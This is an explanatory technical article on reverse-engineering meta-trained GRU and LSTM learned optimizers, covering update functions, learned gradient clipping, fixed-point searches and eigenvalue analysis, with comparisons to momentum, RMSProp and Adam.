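# Reverse-engineering learned optimizers with dynamical-systems analysis

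## What a learned optimizer is and how the studied ones were trained

A learned optimizer is a neural network that updates the parameters of another neural network during training. Parameters are the numbers that determine what a network computes, and training changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. An optimizer is the rule that turns information about those errors into a change of the parameters. Researchers have mostly written such rules by hand as short formulas, and the best known are gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam. To make a learned optimizer, they instead train a network on many optimization problems until its updates work well.

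A learned optimizer is a large collection of fitted numbers that comes without an explanation of why it works. Momentum has such an explanation, which people can use to find its flaws and improve on it. In *Reverse Engineering Learned Optimizers Reveals Known and Novel Mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and three colleagues at Google asked whether learned optimizers were "simply learning a clever combination of known techniques" or had arrived at behaviour that nobody had yet proposed. They also asked how anyone would recognize a new technique if a network had found one. They used tools from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes from step to step under a fixed rule. They reported finding momentum, gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules and a new form of learning-rate adaptation. It is unclear from that list whether these mechanisms make up the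 whole update rule or only the parts of it that already had names.

### The standard update rules

A loss function f takes the parameters x and returns one number, which measures how badly the network does on its data. The gradient g gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. A small enough step against the slope therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent does nothing else. For a single parameter at iteration k,

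x(k+1) = x(k) − α·g(k)

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Altinel (2025), in *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, traces the idea to a paper by Cauchy from 1847 and gives 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as typical learning rates. In everyday deep learning the gradient comes from a small random sample of the data, so it is a noisy estimate of the true slope.

Momentum adds a memory, the velocity v, which accumulates past gradients and lets old ones fade:

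v(k+1) = β·v(k) − α·g(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) + v(k+1)

β is usually 0.9. If the gradient stays constant, the velocity builds up until each step is 1/(1 − β) times as long as the gradient-descent step, which is ten times as long when β is 0.9. If the gradient flips sign at every iteration, the steps settle at about half the gradient-descent length. Momentum therefore speeds up movement along a steady slope and reduces oscillation across a narrow valley.

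RMSProp remembers something else, a running average s of the squared gradient, and divides by its root:

s(k+1) = γ·s(k) + (1 − γ)·g(k)²

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·g(k) / (√s(k+1) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with larger past gradients get smaller effective steps.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps both kinds of memory:

m(k+1) = β₁·m(k) + (1 − β₁)·g(k)

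s(k+1) = β₂·s(k) + (1 − β₂)·g(k)²

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. After t steps, m̂ is m divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ, and ŝ is s divided by 1 − β₂ᵗ. With the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the correction reduces the first step from about 3.2α to α, whatever the gradient.

Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, classify these rules by how their steps change when the loss is multiplied by a constant c. Under gradient descent and momentum, every step grows by the factor c. Under RMSProp and Adam, the steps stay the same (ignoring ε) because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update and cancels. Adam and RMSProp adapt the learning rate in this specific way, so a neural network that appears to "adapt its learning rate" is not necessarily doing the same thing.

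Two common additions are gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules. Clipping stops the update from growing once the gradient passes some threshold. A schedule makes α depend on the iteration number; α usually falls over the run, sometimes after rising during a warm-up.

### State, transition and readout

All of these rules carry some numbers from one step to the next, revise them when a new gradient comes in, and compute a parameter change from them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write this as two equations:

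h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

The optimizer state h is the list of numbers the optimizer keeps between steps. The transition F computes the next state, h(k+1), from the current state, h(k), and the gradient. The readout w is a fixed list of weights, one per entry of h, and the weighted sum w·h(k+1) is the update. F, w and the initial state completely specify an optimizer.

Momentum fits this form exactly. Its state is the single number v, its transition is F(h, g) = βh − αg, and its readout weight is 1. Gradient descent is the case β = 0, where the transition ignores the old state and the optimizer has no memory. Both transitions are linear, and engineers have well-developed methods for linear systems. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) writes gradient descent, momentum (which it calls the heavy-ball method) and Nesterov's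 accelerated method in this form to study their convergence.

Adam needs a nonlinear readout, one that can divide. Take its state to be the two averages m and s. If every gradient doubles, m doubles and s quadruples, but Adam's update stays the same. No fixed weighted sum of m and s behaves like that. *Riemannian Lyapunov Framework* (2026), for example, allows a nonlinear readout by pairing a memory transition with a general direction map, which may normalize, clip or take signs.

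A linear readout can still produce Adam's update if the state has a further entry u. F carries out the division and stores the finished update in u, and w picks out u alone. The state then also needs a step counter for the bias correction. A network with a linear readout can imitate Adam only by doing the equivalent of the division inside its transition, so an investigator has no reason to expect two separate averages that are divided at the end.

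### Meta-training

In a learned optimizer F is a neural network, and its weights have to come from somewhere. Meta-training finds them by treating a whole optimization run as one long computation:

1. Draw a problem from some family, together with starting values for its parameters.
2. Run the learned optimizer on it for a set number of steps and record the loss at each.
3. Average those losses. This average is the meta-objective, the score to minimize.
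4. Differentiate the average with respect to the optimizer's own weights. The chain rule makes this possible, because those weights produced every update along the way.
5. Let an ordinary optimizer, usually Adam, adjust the weights, then start again with a new problem.

The run in step 2 is the inner loop and the adjustment of the weights is the outer loop. Unrolling means laying out the run step by step so that one can differentiate through it. Some work, such as *L-SR1* (2025), sums the losses instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale when runs have a fixed length.

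Unrolling takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store every intermediate step, and the derivatives can explode as they pass back through a long chain. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, notes that most methods of this kind unroll only tens of iterations, while solving the same problems from scratch may take 100,000 to more than a million. The standard way to save memory is truncation, which means differentiating through only the last stretch of steps. This biases the derivative, since the omitted steps also affected the outcome. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe meta-training as still biased toward short unrolls.

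The idea of using a recurrent network, which carries a state from step to step, as an optimizer goes back to the 1990s. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). A recurrent network that took in the gradients of tens of thousands of parameters at once would need an enormous state and number of weights, so they ran a separate copy of a small network for each parameter being optimized. This network was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network) with 20 units in each layer. The copies share weights, but each keeps its own state, so two parameters with different histories can get different updates from the same gradient.

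This coordinate-wise design lets one small network optimize a problem of any size, and the order of the parameters makes no difference. However, each copy of the network has no information about the others, so it can clip only its own coordinate. It can't, for example, clip by the length of the whole gradient vector, because that length depends on every coordinate. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe an extension that makes this possible by averaging the values of special cells across the copies.

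To simplify training further, Andrychowicz and colleagues unrolled only 20 steps at a time of each 100-step optimization in their main experiments. They also treated each incoming gradient as if it did not depend on the optimizer's earlier updates, to avoid computing second derivatives. The resulting optimizers beat tuned versions of stochastic gradient descent, RMSProp, Adam and Nesterov's method on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. But the optimizer no longer worked well when they replaced the digit network's sigmoid units with ReLU units, a very common alternative. Lv and colleagues report that the loss rose dramatically on runs much longer than 200 steps. Apart from some plots of proposed updates in an appendix, the 2016 paper did not examine how the optimizers worked.

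### The optimizers that the 2020 study took apart

Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept the coordinate-wise recurrent design and used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate state from the old state and the input, then mixes the two states in proportions set by learned gates. In the 2020 version of the study, the GRU has 256 units, so each parameter of the problem has its own state of 256 numbers. The readout is linear, and meta-training also sets the starting state. In total, the optimizer has roughly 200,000 adjustable numbers, compared with two for momentum.

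The network's only input is the gradient of the one parameter it is updating. It doesn't receive the loss, the iteration number, or a label for the parameter's layer, so any change in its behaviour during a run has to come through h. This restriction makes the system much easier to study, but also unlike many later designs, such as VeLO and Celo2, which give the network hand-built features.

The researchers trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. Each task is a family of problems, from which they drew fresh examples for training and testing.

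The first is linear regression, with the loss f(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² for random A and b. Each loss is a convex bowl with the same curvature at every point, and most of the theory of optimizers concerns bowls like this. The problems differ mainly in how stretched the bowl is.

The second is the Rosenbrock function, f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a classic test with a curved, narrow valley and a single minimum at (1, 1). Only the starting point varies, with x drawn between −2 and 2 and y between −1 and 3. Two copies of the GRU run side by side, one for each parameter.

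The third task is training a neural network on "two moons", a toy dataset of points that form two interlocking crescents in the plane. The network has three hidden layers of 64 tanh units, for a total of roughly 8,600 parameters, and the problems within this task differ only in the network's initial weights.

The fourth, which the authors added for the version published at NeurIPS in 2021, is the training of a small convolutional network on MNIST.

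The researchers chose the first three tasks because these run quickly and cover convex and non-convex losses in few and many dimensions. These tasks are also deterministic, so their gradients have no sampling noise. This simplifies the analysis, but it removes one of the main reasons people use momentum and decaying learning rates in practice, which is to average out noise. The optimizers trained on these tasks therefore learned mechanisms for handling curvature and starting conditions.

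*Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, the supplement to the published version, describes how the optimizers were trained. Each inner run lasted 200 steps, and the researchers differentiated through all 200, which avoids truncation bias. The training did not reward good behaviour after step 200. For each update to the optimizer's weights, the researchers averaged the gradient over 32 runs, and they made 5,000 updates using Adam. Training each optimizer took 160,000 runs, or 32 million inner steps, and a few hours on a single core of Google's TPUv2 chip.

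For comparison, the researchers tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam separately on every task. For each rule, they drew 2,500 combinations of settings at random from a grid and kept the one with the best meta-objective, the same score they had used to train the GRU. They also checked that the winning values never lay on the edge of the grid. The learned optimizer had the lowest average meta-objective on all four tasks, measured on 64 new test problems for each task.

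The comparison is fair within its terms. The search covered a learning rate and β for momentum, a learning rate and γ for RMSProp, and a learning rate and two decay rates for Adam. It included no learning-rate schedule or clipping threshold, though practitioners routinely use both. The GRU therefore beat optimizers with well-chosen constants, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead would remain against momentum with a tuned schedule. This matters because a schedule is one of the mechanisms later reported inside the GRU.

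The meta-objective also explains why momentum scores worse than the learned optimizer on regression, even though it keeps lowering the loss late in the run and ends at a lower value. The score averages the loss over the whole run, so the early steps, when losses are large, affect it most. In a 200-step run that starts at a loss of 1, one step at that loss adds 0.005 to the average, while a hundred steps at a loss of 0.001 add only 0.0005 in total. An optimizer can therefore score well by lowering the loss quickly, even if it then stops improving. "Outperforms" in this study means a lower average loss over 200 steps, so a user who cares only about the final loss might still prefer momentum on regression.

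The score can also be the final loss alone. Lv and colleagues trained their own optimizer this way and found that it performed slightly better, but *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) still uses the average loss. Some of what an investigator finds inside a learned optimizer, such as a tendency to take large early steps, may reflect the choice of score as much as any property of the problems.

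The main results come from four networks, the best-performing optimizer for each task. All four are GRUs, and each is specialized to one family of small problems. Choosing the best performer makes sense if the aim is to explain good performance. But one network per task is not enough to tell whether a feature of, say, the Rosenbrock optimizer comes from the Rosenbrock problem, from GRUs in general, or from that one training run.

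## The update function and gradient clipping

Nobody can read off from a state of 256 numbers what an optimizer will do next. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore start with something simpler. They hold the state h fixed, feed in a range of gradients g, and plot the parameter change that each one produces. The resulting curve is the update function:

Δx(g) = w·F(h, g)

The curve depends on the optimizer's state, but it always maps a single gradient value to a single update value. A 256-unit network can therefore be plotted on the same axes as a rule like momentum, whose state is a single number.

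The effective learning rate is the absolute value of this curve's slope at g = 0, since the slope is negative for an optimizer that moves against the gradient. The researchers measure the slope at zero because the curves they describe are straight in the middle and flatten only towards the ends.

### Known techniques as curves

The table gives the updates that four standard rules produce for four gradients. All the rules use a learning rate α of 0.01. Clipping cuts the gradient off at 2, momentum has β = 0.9 and a stored velocity v of −0.02, and RMSProp has γ = 0.9.

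| Rule | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 10 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Gradient descent with clipping | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Momentum | −0.018 | −0.028 | −0.118 | −1.018 |
| RMSProp, s = 1 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.030 | −0.032 |
| RMSProp, s = 100 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.010 | −0.030 |

The update function of gradient descent is a straight line with slope −α, and it never changes because gradient descent has no memory. With clipping, the function follows the same line until the gradient's magnitude reaches the threshold, and is flat beyond it.

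Momentum shifts the whole line vertically by βv, here −0.018, without changing its slope. The parameter keeps decreasing even when the gradient is zero, and the update is zero only when the gradient is −1.8. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that the curve shifts downward as the optimizer picks up positive momentum. In their formula, Δx = βv − αg, a positive v shifts the curve upward, so their statement is correct only if "positive momentum" means a run of positive gradients. In a learned optimizer, a shift like this indicates momentum, which the linear analysis of the state then links to a particular direction in state space.

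In RMSProp, the slope depends on s, the running average of squared gradients. When s goes from 1 to 100, the effective learning rate falls from 0.0105 to 0.00105. The RMSProp rows also level off at large gradients, although the rule has no clipping step. The current gradient enters s before the division, so a very large gradient is divided by a number roughly proportional to its own size, and the update can never exceed α/√(1 − γ), or 0.032. Adam levels off for the same reason. Kingma and Ba derive the bound α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), which is about 3.2α at the default settings. Adam's update is largest when a parameter's gradient has been zero at every step until the current one.

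### The plots of 2016

Before Maheswaranathan and colleagues, Andrychowicz and colleagues had drawn such curves in an appendix to their 2016 paper. They examined an LSTM optimizer trained on "neural art", the task of repainting a photograph in the style of another picture, where the parameters are the pixel values of the image. They picked single parameters, each one colour channel of one pixel, and followed them over 32 steps. At each step they plotted the update the LSTM would make for every possible value of the current gradient. They did the same for gradient descent and Adam, giving all three optimizers the gradient history from the LSTM's run.

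The LSTM's curve often looked like a step, as Adam's did, with one roughly constant update for negative gradients and another for positive ones. But some of the LSTM's steps went in the opposite direction from Adam's, with larger gradients producing larger updates. If the gradient and the update are both signed, the optimizer responded to a steeper upward slope by moving the parameter further up it, or less far down. Andrychowicz and colleagues called this surprising and did not explain it. None of the four techniques in the table produces such a curve.

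The step shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from the preprocessing as much as from anything the LSTM learned. Instead of the raw gradient, this LSTM received the logarithm of the gradient's size and, separately, its sign, except for gradients smaller than about 0.00005 in size. The sign input jumps from −1 to 1 near zero, which makes a step easy to produce, and the logarithm compresses the differences between larger gradients.

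### Saturation and the gradients an optimizer meets

In the 2020 study, the learned optimizers' update functions flatten at large gradients, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe as a soft form of gradient clipping. They plotted these functions at the initial state, in which every parameter starts. Beneath each curve, they plotted how often gradients of each size occurred on the task. The second plot is needed to tell whether the flattening affects training, because a curve that flattens at gradients of 50 clips nothing if no gradient exceeds 5.

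On the Rosenbrock function, most gradients fall on the straight part of the update curve, but a small but non-negligible fraction are large enough to reach the flat part, where the optimizer clips them. On linear regression, the curve is nearly straight over the range of gradients that occur, so the optimizer hardly clips.

*Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* offers a tentative explanation for the Rosenbrock result, which the function's formula makes plausible. At (0, 0), on the floor of the valley, the slope in x is −2. At (−2, −1), a corner of the region from which the researchers drew starting points, it is −4,006. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent would move x by 0.02 from the first point and by about 40 from the second, in a region only four units wide. A rule with a linear update function needs a learning rate small enough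 for the steep walls, which makes it slow along the floor. An update function that flattens for large gradients allows long steps in the valley without enormous ones outside it. The regression losses have the same curvature everywhere, so this reason for clipping doesn't apply to them.

### From shape to function

A GRU's update function has to level off at large gradients, whatever its training, so even a GRU with random weights would "clip" a large enough gradient. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) proves that a GRU state whose entries all lie between −1 and 1 stays in that range for any input. Each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a candidate value. The candidate is the output of a tanh function, so both values lie between −1 and 1, and so does their average. The update is a fixed weighted sum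 of the state's entries, so it is bounded too.

The evidence for learned clipping therefore has to come from where the saturation begins relative to the gradients that the optimizer receives, not from the saturation itself. The contrast between Rosenbrock and regression is suggestive but not conclusive. The output of a tanh unit that multiplies its input by a weight a starts to level off when the gradient reaches about 1/a. With weights between 0.1 and 1, which are ordinary for an untrained network, that happens at gradients between 1 and 10. The regression plot covers gradients up to 5, and the Rosenbrock plot covers gradients up to 1,000. So an update function that meta-training had barely changed could look nearly straight in the regression plot and saturated in the Rosenbrock plot.

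One could test these explanations by dividing the Rosenbrock function by 1,000 and meta-training again. The bend should move inward as the gradients shrink if the optimizer learned to clip because of the valley, but the new curve should be almost straight if the bend was an artifact of the architecture.

The position of the bend is better evidence of whether the curve shows clipping or the kind of normalization that RMSProp performs. In RMSProp, the bend is at a gradient of about 3√s when γ is 0.9, so it moves from 3 to 30 when s rises from 1 to 100, whereas a clipping threshold doesn't move. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that the thresholds are consistent throughout the optimizer's state space, which fits clipping but not normalization.

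Whether clipping helps depends on the problem. *To Clip or not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyzes linear regression when each gradient comes from a single random data point. Clipping shrinks both the average step towards the solution, which it multiplies by μ, and the mean squared size of the gradient noise, which it multiplies by ν. When the clipped and unclipped methods each use their best learning rate, clipping speeds up training if and only if μ²/ν is greater than 1.

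For Gaussian data, μ is the fraction of gradients that are not clipped. If this is 90%, μ² is 0.81, and clipping helps only if it reduces the mean square to below 81% of its original value. With Gaussian noise, clipping reduces it only to 83%, and Marshall and colleagues prove that no other threshold improves on leaving the gradients unclipped. When the noise is usually zero and occasionally large, a few data points account for much of the mean square, so clipping can reduce it enough to help.

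These results concern noisy gradients, while the regression and Rosenbrock tasks in the 2020 study have noiseless gradients. In those tasks, a saturating curve can only protect against changes in steepness. On MNIST, where each gradient comes from a random batch of 100 images, it could also filter noise.

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, found a similar effect in LSTM optimizers trained on small MNIST networks. They estimated how heavy-tailed the noise was, meaning how often extreme values occur. The noise in the LSTM's updates was much less heavy-tailed than the noise in the gradients it received and, except for some moments early in training, generally less heavy-tailed than the noise in Adam's updates. They call this "noise clipping". The updates still varied more from batch to batch than those of gradient descent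 or Adam, so removing the extremes did not make the steps more uniform. However, an LSTM's output is also bounded, and a bounded quantity can't have truly heavy tails. As with the GRU's saturation, this result needs to be checked by measuring how many of the gradients reach the flat part of the update function.

Some later optimizers receive a clipped gradient as an input, so an investigator could not count clipping as a discovery in them. *PyLO* (2025), which describes a PyTorch library for learned optimizers, lists such a gradient among VeLO's inputs.

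### The backward slope on MNIST

For the optimizer trained on MNIST, the update function turns around past a certain gradient, so that a larger gradient produces a smaller step. It doesn't level off within the range of the plot, which contradicts the study's general statement that update functions are always straight in the middle and saturate at the extremes. The researchers saw this behavior in several optimizers trained from different random seeds. They don't explain it, and they write that its benefit, if it has one, "remains a mystery".

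A GRU can produce a curve that peaks and comes back down. The bound on its state limits the curve's height but doesn't prevent a peak, and its gates can easily create one. If a large gradient pushes a gate towards keeping the old state, that gradient has little effect on the state. But the architecture alone poorly explains why the curve turns at such small gradients. The MNIST plot covers gradients only up to 0.01. If the raw gradient goes straight into the GRU, as the description of the training suggests, units with ordinary weights would respond almost linearly over that range, so meta-training must have made the network far more sensitive to small gradients.

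Adam provides a partial parallel. *AdaShift* (2018) points out that Adam's average of squared gradients, s, is correlated with the current gradient, which weakens the effect of large gradients and strengthens that of small ones. By itself, this only flattens the curve. When Adam also has momentum stored in m, the step can shrink as the gradient grows, because a large gradient also increases the divisor applied to the stored momentum. For example, take β₁ = β₂ = 0.9 and m = s = 1, late enough in a run that bias correction is negligible. A gradient of 1 then gives a step of α, while a gradient of 10 gives a step of only 0.58α. With the default β₂ of 0.999 and the same state, the step starts to shrink only when the gradient exceeds 111, and it falls by at most about 4%.

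In Adam, however, this happens only when the new gradient has the same sign as m, and not at all when m is zero, as it is at the start of a run. The MNIST curve comes from the learned optimizer's initial state, so the parallel would hold only if that state, which meta-training also sets, already behaved like stored momentum.

Noise is a more plausible explanation for the backward slope. MNIST is the only one of the four tasks with random batches, and Marshall and colleagues note that in some noisy settings the size of a gradient indicates how much to trust the data point behind it. In such a setting, an optimizer might do better to discount a very large gradient than to cap it. Training the same optimizer on full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise, would test this guess. If the backward slope still appeared, noise could not be the cause.

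To find out whether the slope matters, one could run the trained optimizer with the slope removed. At each step, the modified optimizer would find the gradient at which the current curve turns. Whenever the actual gradient lies beyond that point, it would apply the update from the peak but still evolve its state from the true gradient. One could then compare its average loss with the original optimizer's on the same test problems and batches. If hardly any gradients lie beyond the turn, the two runs will be nearly identical and the slope has little practical effect. If the loss rises without the slope, the slope was helping. A second version would also feed the capped gradient into the state, to check whether the slope protects the state more than the current step.

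A rise in the loss wouldn't establish that the slope itself helps, because the rest of the network adapted to it during meta-training and might perform worse after any change. A stronger test is to meta-train new optimizers that can't slope backwards. If they reached the same average loss, the slope would be only one of several solutions and not a major finding.

### What a curve at one state leaves out

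Andrychowicz and colleagues remarked that optimizers are inherently difficult to visualize because each update depends on all the earlier steps in the run. A plot at the initial state is exact for step 1, but by step 2, two parameters with different gradients already have different states and possibly different curves. This matters less for the Rosenbrock optimizer because its thresholds are consistent. On MNIST, the update functions "change dramatically" from one resting state to another, so the initial curve may be a poor guide to step 150. The comparison with the gradients has a related weakness. It uses gradients from whole runs but only the curve from the first step, so it doesn't measure the fraction of gradients that saturated when they arrived.

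The update function also shows only the immediate response to a gradient. Under momentum with α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, a single gradient of 1 moves the parameter by −0.01 immediately and by −0.1 in total as the velocity decays. The effective learning rate measures only the immediate change, which is a tenth of the total.

Two optimizers can have the same update function at zero velocity and still behave differently. For example, one version of momentum might clip the gradient at 1 before adding it to the velocity, while another adds the full gradient and clips only the final step at 0.01. Their update functions are identical when the velocity is zero, but they respond differently to a single gradient of 100 followed by zeros. The first version moves the parameter by 0.1 in total. The second stores a velocity of −1, takes 44 steps at the maximum length before the velocity falls below the limit,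 and moves the parameter by 0.54 in total.

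## Fixed points and the linear approximation around them

The transition F, not the update function, determines where the optimizer's state goes next. F has far too many inputs and outputs to plot, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues look for its fixed points, the states it leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, even a complicated transition is almost linear, and linear systems can be solved completely.

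A fixed point is a state h* that the optimizer maps to itself while the gradient stays at a constant value g*:

h* = F(h*, g*)

For momentum, the fixed point is the velocity at which the steps stop growing under a constant gradient g*, h* = −αg*/(1 − β). A GRU has no such formula, so its fixed points require a numerical search.

### The search

1. Choose a gradient g* and hold it constant. Zero is the usual first choice, because it shows what the memory does when nothing new comes in.
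2. Define q(h) = ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖², which is half the squared distance that the state h would move in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.
3. Take many states that the optimizer visited on real problems, and adjust each of them by gradient descent to make q smaller. The optimizer's own weights stay as they are.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen threshold, and merge the duplicates.
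5. At each remaining point, compute the Jacobian J, a 256 × 256 table of the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Also compute the input vector b, which holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the gradient.
6. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J.

The method comes from neuroscience. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for recurrent networks in general and explained why minimizing q is better than running a network until it stops. Running a network forward finds only the fixed points that attract nearby states, and running it backward finds only those that repel them in every direction. Neither finds a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. Their example has two state variables, attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), and a saddle at (0, 0). Minimizing q from different starting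 states finds all three.

The number of starting states varies widely between studies. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from 10,000 states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each of two rhythms, all close to the network's average activity, and accepts a point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰. Even a large number of starting states does not guarantee that the search finds every fixed point.

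The threshold matters because most accepted points are only approximately fixed. Suppose q, averaged over the units and defined without the factor ½, is 10⁻⁸. Each unit then changes by about 0.0001 per step. Even if the drift never slowed or changed direction, it would total about 0.02 over a 200-step run, which is small for units that range from −1 to 1. Such a point is effectively fixed for an optimizer trained on 200 steps, though perhaps not for one that runs for 100,000.

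### From eigenvalues to memory

Near a fixed point, the first-order approximation of the transition is

h(k+1) − h* ≈ J·(h(k) − h*) + b·(g(k) − g*)

An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J only scales a displacement, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. After k steps, a displacement along that direction has been multiplied by λᵏ. If 0 < λ < 1, the displacement halves every ln 2 / ln(1/λ) steps.

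| Eigenvalue | Steps until half is left | Left after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | less than a billionth |
| 0.99 | 69 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 82% |
| 1 | never halves | 100% |

Displacements grow if λ is larger than 1 and change sign at every step if λ is negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation. Their magnitude gives the rate of decay or growth, and their angle gives the speed of the rotation.

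An attractor is a fixed point to which all nearby states return, which happens when every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. A slow point is a state that moves so little per step that a linear approximation around it is still useful. For this, Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to outweigh both the leftover drift and the quadratic term. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) reserves the word "ghost" for a slow point that attracts states from every direction except the slow one, funneling them into one slow passage. A line attractor is a continuous curve of fixed or slow points. The eigenvalue along the curve is close to 1, so the state stays wherever an input has pushed it along the curve, while displacements away from the curve die out. A line attractor can therefore store a continuous quantity, such as a running total.

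A slow eigenvalue doesn't show that an optimizer uses the memory. A gradient also has to enter that memory, and the readout has to pick it up. Each eigenvalue has a right eigenvector r, the direction in which the state holds the displacement, and a left eigenvector ℓ, which determines how much of an input enters it. If one gradient exceeds g* by one unit, the eigenmode changes the update k steps later by

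(w·r)(ℓ·b)λᵏ

An eigenmode has no effect if either of the first two factors is zero, even when λ = 0.999. The linear optimizer's full response is the sum of this expression over all eigenmodes, which has the form of momentum with several decay rates.

In the 2020 study, the optimizers for regression, Rosenbrock and two moons each settled at a single fixed point. The researchers checked this by measuring the variance of the states across test problems, which shrank to zero over the run. On MNIST the variance stayed high because different parameters ended up at different places along a line of approximate fixed points.

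### Networks that remember

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three independent bits. A brief pulse on one of three inputs sets that input's bit to +1 or −1, and the network has to hold the value until the next pulse on that input. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. Sussillo and Barak then varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. At intermediate strengths, increasing the pulse brought the state closer to a saddle, and stronger pulses carried it over to the next attractor. This experiment is better evidence of the saddles' role than the map of fixed points alone, because it tests how a saddle affects the state when the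 input changes.

Language tasks gave the method a harder test. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, arranged along a line. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network was mostly counting positive and negative words. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest eigenmode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, meaning that an input's effect fades to 37% after that many words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words. An average review has about 175 words, so at the end of the review the slowest eigenmode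 still retains about 84% of the first word's effect, while the next two retain about 17%.

The researchers acknowledged that this explanation is incomplete. A counter ignores word order, so it can't handle a phrase like "not bad". On Yelp, the GRU reached 95.8% accuracy and a simple word-counting model reached 93.4%, a difference the line attractor doesn't explain. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes attractors that form a line for two classes, a triangle for three, and the corresponding higher-dimensional shape for more.

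### Adam at zero gradient

Adam is a useful check on the method because everyone knows how it works. What follows is an original derivation from Adam's equations, not a published result. It leaves out the bias correction. Adam's state is then just m and s, the running averages of the gradient and its square, which keep fractions β₁ and β₂ of their old values at every step. Under a constant gradient g*, they stop changing at m* = g* and s* = (g*)². Neither memory affects the other, so the Jacobian has β₁ and β₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are β₁ and β₂ for every g*. The input vector is

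b = (1 − β₁, 2(1 − β₂)g*)

At g* = 0, the second entry is zero. With the default settings, the linear approximation therefore has a momentum mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a much slower mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.999, that does not respond to gradients. Someone who ranked the modes by their response to gradients would discard the slower mode, which adapts the learning rate.

This happens because g² has zero slope at g = 0. A gradient of 0.01 adds 0.001 to m but only 0.0000001 to s. The update to any smooth memory of gradient size also has zero slope there if it treats positive and negative gradients alike. A GRU could therefore store the size of recent gradients, and a linear approximation at zero gradient would not show it.

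The division in Adam's update causes a second problem. At the fixed point, m/(√s + ε) becomes m/ε, so the linear version of Adam is momentum with an enormous learning rate. With α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, if the first gradient after a long run of zero gradients is 1, the linear version takes a step of length 10,000, while the real Adam takes one of about 0.003. The two agree only when the gradient is far smaller than 3 × 10⁻⁷. Storing the finished update in the state, as a linear readout requires, adds an eigenvalue of 0 to the Jacobian but doesn't fix the problem.

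Linearizing at another gradient brings the adaptation back. At g* = 1, the second entry of b is 0.002, and the approximate update is

−α·[1 + (m − 1) − ½(s − 1)]

Suppose the gradient now rises to 1.1 and stays there. The first memory rises by 0.1 within a few dozen steps, making the steps about 10% longer. In the linear model, the second memory rises by 0.2, but only over several thousand steps. The two changes eventually cancel and the step returns to α, as it does in Adam, whose step under a constant gradient doesn't depend on the gradient's size. After 200 steps, the step is still too long by 8.2% in the linear model and 8.0% in Adam.

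It is therefore essential to sweep g* over the gradients that occur in a task, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues do when they study learning-rate adaptation. Computing the second derivative of F with respect to the gradient at g* = 0 also helps, and takes less computation. For Adam, this derivative is zero for m and 2(1 − β₂) for s, so it detects only s, the memory that the first derivative misses.

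### Accuracy away from the fixed point

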